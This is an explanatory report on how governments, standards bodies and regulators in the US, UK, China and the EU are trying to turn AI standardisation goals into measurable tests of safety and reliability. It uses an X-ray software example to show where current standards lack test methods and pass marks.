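# How a government can turn goals for AI standards into tests of safety and reliability

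## What would it mean for a government to lead AI standardisation?

AI standardisation is the process of agreeing, in published documents, on how to define, build, measure and manage artificial intelligence. Committees of engineers, company staff, academics and officials do most of this work, and most of what they write is not binding until a law, contract or buyer refers to it. Governments have a commercial interest in these standards because firms whose methods are adopted have an advantage over firms that must adapt. They also have an interest in safety, because a regulator can hardly require an AI system to be reliable when nobody has agreed how to assess reliability. Officials often treat these two interests as one, though a government can succeed commercially without making any progress on safety.

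A government can announce that it is leading AI standardisation much faster than it can build a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Such a test needs a definition, a method, data, a laboratory, a threshold and a consequence for failing, and one organisation rarely supplies them all.

### What a test needs

Suppose a health ministry announces that AI software for reading chest X-rays must be reliable. Somebody must first define "reliable", which might mean that the software finds collapsed lungs consistently across different hospitals, scanners and patients. Somebody must then choose a test method, including how many images to use, which doctors settle the right answer and how to score an uncertain reading. The testers need images that the developers have never seen (sequestered data), because software trained on the test images can score well by memorising them. They also need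 computers, staff, a secure place to work and a threshold, say two missed cases in a hundred. If a product misses five, there must be a consequence, such as the ministry blocking its sale.

This example illustrates the field's main terms. The X-rays and the scoring rule together make a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. A benchmark produces scores and rankings but does not set a passing score. A testbed is the facility where the testing happens, including its data, computers, software, staff and access rules, all of which need ongoing maintenance. A standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Here a standard could set the scoring method, so that laboratories in Lyon and Ohio get comparable results, or it could set the passing score. Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks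 whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial enough for others to trust its findings.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend. A test of software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays has poor construct validity if the software can pass by spotting the chest drains doctors have already put into patients with the condition. Repeatability is the consistency of the test's results. Both are qualities of the test, whereas the reliability the ministry cares about is how consistently the product performs correctly over repeated use and in varied conditions.

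### Three kinds of standard

"Meets AI standards" can mean very different things, because the one word covers three sorts of document. A child's car seat shows the difference.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. Under ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, a car-seat maker can be certified for keeping records, training staff and correcting faults without the auditor ever seeing a crash test. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company can meet it without submitting any of its models to an outside test. Such standards are the easiest to write because a committee can agree on record-keeping without agreeing on how to measure anything.

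A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. ISO 6487 does this for the instruments in vehicle impact tests, so that acceleration readings from different crash laboratories are comparable. It sets no limit on how much acceleration a child may undergo. For AI, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of ISO/IEC 24027, which the British Standards Institution uses to make its auditors' measurements of bias consistent. That document is formally a technical report, which is weaker than a standard because it provides information and guidance but no requirements.

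A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach. Under the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213, testers strap a dummy into a child car seat, put the seat on a sled and simulate a frontal crash at about 48 km/h. The dummy's chest acceleration must stay under 60 g, except for spikes totalling no more than three milliseconds, and the standard also sets limits for the head. Makers certify their own seats, and the regulator buys samples and tests them.

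An AI performance standard would resemble the X-ray rule above, under which a system could not be sold if it exceeded a set number of misses on images no developer had seen. Most AI systems have no such standard. In 2025 the UK government cited standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and cybersecurity, but conceded that technical standards for AI were still developing, which left it unclear what requirements AI systems, or the firms checking them, should have to meet.

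Garance Burke's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) draws the same contrast with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes vehicles with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national standards. AI companies have mostly submitted to testing voluntarily. The gap is partly political and partly technical. A good crash test stays useful for decades because the human body stays the same, whereas AI models and the ways they fail change several times a year.

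### Who does what

Measurement institutes develop measurement methods and supply the calibrations and reference materials that laboratories need to get consistent results. Examples are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Standards bodies run the committees that write standards by consensus. They include ISO and IEC internationally, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, and the engineers' association IEEE. Regulators such as NHTSA enforce the law and can order a recall. AI safety or security institutes, which governments began to set up in late 2023, test the most capable models, usually by agreement with the developer. Accreditation bodies, such as Britain's UKAS, judge whether laboratories and certifiers are fit to do their work.

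In practice the roles overlap. NIST does measurement research, accredits laboratories and houses the American centre for testing advanced AI. In the European Union, the law ties regulators to standards bodies. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard" and cites the result in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it satisfies the matching legal requirements. In China, ministries set the programme of standards themselves.

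This division of labour limits what "leading" can mean. Each participating country has one vote in an ISO committee, so no government can lead there by decree. Yet NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the testing centre's tasks helping industry to write voluntary standards and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A government controls only its own measurement research, testbeds, test data, purchasing rules, laws and spending. Its leadership would matter most for safety if it used these well enough that other countries relied on its tests because the results were reliable.

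### Why American agencies now write "super intelligence"

The "SI" in that phrase stands for "super intelligence", which here means AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026, directing executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and documents already issued keep their wording. The legal scope is also unchanged, because the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. An American "SI standard" could therefore apply to a spam filter, although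 the industry typically reserves "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump signed the order within a week of suggesting the name in a speech, and the only consultation the order cites is a poll of his social media followers. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

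The next day, NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was called CAISSI by 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the centre asked for public comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much a system adds to what people can do without it.

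For standards work, the main drawback is the added difficulty of working with inconsistent terms. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", Giella reports, and several federal departments use both terms on the same page.

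### What governments have promised

Declarations of leadership contain both goals, which describe an outcome to aim for, and tasks, which assign work to a named body. A few of those tasks are funded.

The American goal is the broadest. The White House published its AI Action Plan, archived in full as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", it called rigorous evaluations "a critical tool in defining and measuring AI reliability and performance". President Biden's 2023 order on AI, archived as AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Trump rescinded that order but kept the aim. On a newer website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House adds a theory of how leadership comes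 about: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". That may well be true of file formats and programming interfaces, but it is much less convincing for safety tests, because the biggest seller has no particular reason to write a test that its own products might fail.

Britain's goal concerns AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. In its roadmap of 3 September 2025, the UK government saw "a unique opportunity to be a world-leader in AI assurance services". China set numerical targets. On 2 July 2024, the industry ministry and three other government bodies undertook in a guideline to produce more than 50 national and industrial AI standards by 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026* (2024). The guideline also calls for participation in more than 20 international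 standards, according to *National Industrial Standards for AI Announced* (Chen, 2024).

However, the number of standards is a poor guide to testing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that one national committee had produced more than 80 AI standards by about July 2025. Because that is a running total, it does not show whether China has met the 2024 target. It also does not show how many of these standards contain a test that a product could fail.

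The American plan assigns tasks to specific agencies. NIST, including its testing centre, is to publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes. The centre is to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations. NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation are to support the science of measuring AI, and the Commerce Department is to bring together a consortium to develop new metrics. NIST is also to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards.

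The verbs in these passages are mild (support, convene, explore). For example, regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. None of the passages sets a threshold, or a consequence for a system that does badly. The stated purpose of the testbeds is to let researchers pilot AI systems in secure, real-world settings, and "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market". Such testbeds could also produce evidence about safety, but somebody would have to add that to their instructions.

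Britain's named tasks are more specific and concern the people who do the testing. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, help draw up a skills framework, and map what information assurance firms need from their clients. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced that the consortium now exists, and techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are in charge of measurement work. Yet the UK government put the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope. It also judged the market too immature for certifying assurance methods or accrediting assurance firms, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus that experts have not reached. That worry is fair, but it means Britain could complete every task and still have no test for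 an AI product to pass.

Funding is even scarcer. Britain allocated £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and addressing the risks of highly capable AI. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry updated last July, gives the same figure. The American plan's passages on evaluation and testbeds mention investing but give no amounts.

Some funding did follow. *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found that the National Science Foundation had paid for testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems. The foundation also announced a $400 million network of programmable laboratories, but those are for automating scientific experiments and fall under a different part of the plan.

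The same audit is the best available measure of how much of the American declaration has been carried out. On 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly done and nine as in progress. It could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public evidence. It found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and less where the work needed construction, appropriations or the agreement of companies. Model evaluation had progressed, with several published assessments of Chinese models, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies had used the findings in buying products or protecting critical infrastructure.

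## How does a policy goal become a published standard?

A government that wants its goals for AI to become an international standard has to take them to a committee it does not control. The main committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology. ISO created it in 2017, and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that represents the United States at ISO. A secretariat circulates drafts, organises ballots and keeps projects to their deadlines, so ANSI has some influence over the pace of the work but no extra vote. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* counts 45 published standards from the subcommittee.

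### From proposal to publication

Since 5 October 2026, SC 42 has worked under a new edition of the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which sets a single procedure for ISO and IEC. To illustrate the stages, suppose the British Standards Institution wants an international method for testing software that reads chest X-rays.

The process begins with a new work item proposal, which names a project leader and, if possible, includes a first working draft. The subcommittee's active member countries, known as P-members, then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, though the chair can cut this to eight. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. In a subcommittee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving countries must also nominate experts to do the work.

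A working group of these experts then writes the working draft. National bodies nominate the experts, but they "act in a personal capacity" and do not officially represent their country. This stage has no set length and ends when the group agrees on a text.

Neither ISO nor IEC pays the experts; their employers usually do. The ISO/IEC Directives count "the value of the time spent by Experts" as part of the cost of a standard, along with travel, national bodies' spending and the offices in Geneva. A company that makes X-ray software can easily justify sending an engineer to two years of meetings. This is harder for a hospital that uses the software, and harder still for a patients' charity. The rule that experts act in a personal capacity separates them from their governments but doesn't make them less dependent on their employers.

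In the committee stage, the subcommittee's members have eight weeks to comment on the draft, or up to 16 if the chair allows. Each country forms its view in a national "mirror committee", such as LITD 30 at India's standards bureau, BIS, or INCITS/AI in the United States. The subcommittee must respond to every comment, and it circulates new drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition from an important interest group on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. If consensus is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough. The chair may skip this stage when the working group already agrees.

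All national bodies then get 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the chair can send a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds, and nobody may alter the technical content after that.

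The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks in total (12 + 8 + 12 + 6). Drafting, answering comments and editing take more time. ISO (2026) told its members in May that it would replace the choice of development tracks with one time limit for every project. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

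Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree, doesn't count toward the limit. This exception is important for AI because it lets a committee do the experiments that a credible X-ray test needs without losing its project. The deadline is therefore a poor reason to leave measurement out of a standard.

The deadline can still lead a committee to publish a weaker document. When members cannot settle the technical issues in time, they may publish a Technical Specification, which stands in until they agree on an International Standard. SC 42's series on AI testing consists of Technical Specifications so far.

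### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to get better proposals into this system sooner. According to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the work, people kept telling NIST that they wanted AI standards as soon as possible and that they wanted a much wider range of experts to help write them. It is hard to satisfy both demands, because more participants usually bring more objections.

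NIST collects objections before the formal process starts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments by email and at listening sessions, writes a full "zero draft", revises it and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment, including people whose employers wouldn't pay for them to join a working group.

Most of the time saved would come from the working draft. The later ballots would take as long as before, and other countries could rewrite the text. NIST plans to send its draft on testing to INCITS/AI, which would decide whether to propose it to SC 42. Although the US government talks of dominating international standards, NIST expects in its *Outline* (2025) to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" from then on.

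NIST has made slow progress on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the topic that matters most for safety. TEVV is one of two subjects NIST chose from a list of four. The other is the documentation of models and datasets, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the release of the documentation draft in July 2026. NIST asked for comments on the TEVV outline by 12 September 2025 to shape the first full text. On 30 July 2026, almost 17 months into the pilot, NIST still listed the TEVV draft as an outline. If SC 42 accepted a finished draft in spring 2027, the 36-month limit would give it until spring 2030 to reach the final vote.

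NIST's outline uses "evaluation" broadly to mean judging how far something meets documented criteria. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks it against its intended use. X-ray software could pass verification on the clean images described in its specification but fail validation in a hospital with old scanners. Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics using a specified, repeatable procedure.

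The rest of the planned standard would help organisations to set objectives, choose an approach, support the people doing the assessment and report what they could not measure. It would not prescribe any particular test. NIST says on its project page that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods", and the outline puts them in an appendix that NIST expects to be incomplete.

NIST's main reason is that the methods are changing too quickly. Formal methods generally can't prove that a large model will behave correctly, many results give likelihoods rather than firm answers, and findings go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. These are good reasons not to fix one test for every chatbot, but they are much weaker for software that sorts images into categories. NIST describes supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature,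 with plenty of test methods. Software that looks for collapsed lungs typically works this way. NIST could have put methods for such systems in the main text and those for chatbots in the appendix.

Because the finished standard contains neither a test nor a pass mark, two laboratories could follow it and reach different results for the same X-ray software. Using different images and scoring rules, one might find that the software misses 2% of collapsed lungs and the other 8%. Both would have complied, but a hospital could not tell which figure to believe, and a regulator could not cite the standard as a test to pass. The standard would supply mainly the vocabulary for the X-ray test. That would still have some value, since laboratories would explain their uncertainty better and developers and regulators would mean the same thing by "validation".

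Some commenters also wanted the standard to be more demanding or broader. Richards (2025) wrote *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses. He urged NIST to move adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail, from the appendix into the core of the standard. He also asked for monitoring after release and a common scale for the severity of failures. Hugging Face (2025), a platform for sharing AI models, objected that evaluation was broader than NIST's categories, and pointed to benchmarks, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact.

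NIST made a similar choice last August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduces a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. Comments closed on 6 October. A customised assessment can help one hospital decide what to buy, but it does little to make results comparable between hospitals. NIST has also issued more specific guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, but it is not a standard.

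NIST (2025) said when it announced the outline that the framework should work alongside current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. The omission of methods would matter much less if those standards supplied them.

### Which ISO/IEC documents require a measured result?

The main series of standards on testing AI is ISO/IEC 42119. Its overview, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), applies an existing series on software testing to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and then choose practices and techniques to suit them. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by SGS, a company that sells testing and certification, describes Part 2 as groundwork for more specialised guidance.

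ISO/IEC is still developing that guidance. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which people test a system by acting as attackers. ISO/IEC registered that project in April 2025 and describes its content as "technology-agnostic guidance". The catalogue entry for Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) also lists a Part 8, on generative systems that respond to prompts.

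The table lists these with the main documents on AI management and the few others that deal with measurement. It leaves out most of SC 42's output, which includes vocabularies, use cases and data standards.

| Document | Status | Subject | Does it require a measured result from the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard, 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work | No. The organisation chooses its own checks and criteria |
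| ISO/IEC 23894 | Standard, 2023 | Managing AI risks | No. Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Standard, 2025 | Assessing effects on people and society | No. Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Standard, 2025 | Bodies that certify organisations against 42001 | No. The requirements apply to the certifier |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical Specification, 2025 | Choosing tests according to risk | In part. It calls for testing but fixes no score |
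| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Draft, 2026 | Verification and validation | No. Approaches and guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | Red teaming | No. Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In development | Generative systems that respond to prompts | Too early to classify |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical Report, 2021 | Bias | No. Information on how to measure it |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Technical Specification, 2022 | Performance of systems that sort items into categories | Yes, but with no pass mark |
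| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, 2023 | Using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks | It gives a method for getting one, with no pass mark |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that companies most often advertise. One of its controls covers verification and validation, but it requires the organisation to define the measures and the criteria for using them. A certificate is therefore not evidence of how well any system performed.

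TS 4213 comes closest to what the X-ray example needs. It specifies how to calculate and report measures such as recall (here, the share of collapsed lungs that the software finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). SC 42 agreed on it in 2022, which is good evidence that a consensus committee can write test methods where the technology is mature. The specification does not supply X-rays or doctors to determine the correct diagnoses, and it does not set a limit on missed cases.

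The shortage of test methods is a bigger problem than the lack of pass marks. Standards for test methods commonly leave it to others to set limits, as ISO 6487 does for crash tests, but a regulator needs a test method before it can set any limit.

### Should industry or the state lead?

American policy favours standards written by private organisations. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would break another law or be impractical. Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should do this. Officials should join the bodies' committees and take part as equals, without dominating them. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable consensus standard exists must explain why. Under the circular, consensus bodies should be open,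 balance the interests involved and allow appeals.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the people who build a technology know what a test can measure and what it will cost. Companies also tend to adopt standards they helped write, without waiting for a law. An international standard lets them test a product once for many markets. Richards, whose employer represents companies that would have to comply, adds that voluntary standards can adapt to rapid technical change.

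This argument is strongest where everybody gains from agreement. Makers of plugs and sockets all lose if the two do not fit. A safety test is different because a good one may show that some participants' products are unfit for sale. Those participants can send experts to the working group and argue their case in a national mirror committee. Without opposing the standard, they can propose that each organisation "define appropriate criteria", and a tired committee may well accept. The table above does not prove that this happened in SC 42, because immature test methods would also produce a list full of guidance. For large language models, that explanation is quite plausible.

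China gives the state a much larger role. Its standardisation law, revised in 2017, reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety and national security, and the government approves them. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the work on AI safety under the standards administration and the internet regulator. Chinese companies and research institutes help to write the texts, but the state decides which texts it needs and when.

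In February 2024, about six months after China's rules on generative AI services took effect, TC260 published basic security requirements with numerical thresholds, which SC 42 has not done. A developer must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and try at least 1,000 of them on its model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. A developer that doesn't meet the requirements may be unable to register its service for public release.

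Supporters of state direction can point out that this process is fast and that failing has a real consequence. A test with a threshold will catch at least some bad systems and can be improved, while a framework for designing tests catches none until someone uses it to design a test.

The meaning of TC260's numbers depends on what the questions measure. The list of risks begins with political offences, such as inciting people to subvert state power, and also covers discrimination and violations of privacy. A high score is therefore partly evidence of effective censorship. Developers also write the test questions and may carry out the assessment themselves, so they can train a model on the questions it will face. Officials in other countries have no vote in TC260 and little reason to rely on its results. China has shown that a state can get a threshold into use quickly, but the test behind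 it is weak evidence of safety.

A regulator and a standards body can each write part of a test, though both camps tend to argue as if one body had to write all of it. The European Union already divides the work by putting obligations in law and technical detail in standards. American law also allows this, because Circular A-119 does not stop a regulator from setting its own limits. In the rule for child car seats, for example, the government sets the limits itself. A health regulator could do the same for X-ray software without waiting for an international standards vote. It could take its measures from TS 4213, collect images that no developer has seen, and decide how many missed cases to allow.

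## What happened when the European Union tied a law to standards not yet written?

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and relies on standards to explain how to meet them. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By that date the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had published only one of the standards the European Commission had requested, and it dealt with how companies organise their work. The EU had postponed the requirements a few days before the deadline.

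### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. As the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, legislation contains only "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical details. The AI Act's essential requirements are very general. Article 15, for instance, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It sets no numerical limit on the share of collapsed lungs that X-ray software may miss, and it could hardly do so, because it also covers software that ranks job applicants.

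Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, education and migration control. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the one on medical devices. AI in a product covered by those laws is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an outside assessment. X-ray software would typically meet both conditions.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It amended the request in 2025 (as M/613) to match the final law. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, writes the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, much as they do at ISO. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They can explain the law and point out problems,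 but they cannot vote and do not draft.

The Commission then assesses each finished standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

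Once the European Commission cites a standard, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law. Companies may prove compliance in some other way, but this presumption of conformity is valuable to them because, according to the Commission's guidance on harmonised standards, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the X-ray software was built to the official standard, a regulator who suspected that it was unreliable would have to show that it broke the law. A weak standard can therefore do harm once cited, because it protects weak products.

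### How the dates slipped

The 2023 request gave the standards bodies until 30 April 2025. By 2024 the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, was reporting that the work was going more slowly than participants had expected. In February 2025, with two months left, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems that one would expect near the start of a project, in the level of technical detail, in the standards' structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together.

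JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the enquiry vote was positive, the drafts would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

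Experts outside the small group had good grounds to object, because some had worked on these texts for years and could now only comment on what a few colleagues wrote. A bigger problem is that, if there is no formal vote, JTC 21 will leave comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. If a Danish laboratory ran a draft robustness test during the enquiry and got different results each time, JTC 21 could still publish the test unchanged, leaving it to the Commission to notice the fault and refuse to cite the standard.

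In reply to the general concern, CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and pointed out that the enquiry was still open to everybody. That is a fair defence of the enquiry, but an open consultation is much less useful if the responses cannot change the text.

The new procedure also doesn't explain the one success so far, EN 18286 on quality management, because that standard still went to a formal vote. The draft entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the legal effect of its citation to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma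 armonizada*.

### Postponing the law

The AI Act's requirements did not legally depend on standards. They could have taken effect on 2 August 2026, with companies working out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy meant, but the EU decided that this would cost too much.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. The proposal included final dates after which the duties would apply anyway, but until then companies with experts in JTC 21 would have had a reason to prolong work on the standards.

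Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. According to its recital 40, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the new Article 113 contains the same dates. This delays the duties for hiring software by 16 months and those for X-ray software, originally due in August 2027, by a year.

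Other reasons given in the same recital are late guidance and common specifications, and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the law. Even with a complete set of standards, some countries would have had nobody to check compliance.

The postponement will also have effects after it ends, because the Act includes a grace period for any type and model of AI system already on the market when the duties begin. Companies can keep selling such a system without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches its X-ray software in July 2028 could keep selling the same version to new hospitals for years. AI products change often, so many will lose this protection fairly soon, but the rule gives companies a reason to delay redesigning older ones.

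Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Even a reader who disagrees with that can accept the point about time, since the postponement did not produce a test method. The fixed dates are still an improvement on the Commission's proposal. If JTC 21 is late again, the duties will apply without the standards unless legislators change the law a second time.

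### Ten requests and one citation

According to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Most of the published ones are background reports or standards on other subjects, such as the skills of AI ethicists. The table shows the status of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Area requested | Article of the Act | Main document | Status in December 2026 |
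|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Entered enquiry in May 2026; publication forecast for March 2027 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Entered enquiry in May 2026 |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229 series | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229 series | In development |
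| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The risk management draft entered the enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after its due date of 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. JTC 21 had finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). German experts could comment until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, DIN. The logging draft had the same due date but entered the enquiry three weeks later than the risk management draft, according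 to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

The risk management standard is forecast for March 2027, which is already later than the target CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025. Citation will take more time after that. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. If the risk management standard moved as quickly, companies could rely on it from about July 2027, and providers of hiring software would have five months to adapt.

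### Does EN 18286 lead to a product test?

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a documented quality management system. The system must include procedures for design, data management, incident reporting, and testing before, during and after development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for "governance, life cycle control, documentation, and consistency".

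That is an exaggeration, because EN 18286 is a management-system standard. The X-ray company would have to document its testing but could still choose the tests, including tests that used images from only one hospital. The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, so the company would have to show separately that the software met the requirements on accuracy and data.

EN 18286 is still more useful for safety than ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that many companies had hoped to use. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's AI Office had indicated the mismatch by May 2024, according to Smith's *prEN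 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A hospital could reasonably prefer a supplier that follows EN 18286, since that supplier's procedures should at least address risks to patients.

The risk management draft goes a little further. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The X-ray company would have to decide in advance how many missed cases it could accept, and an auditor could then hold it to that number, but another company might choose a number three times as high. That freedom is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

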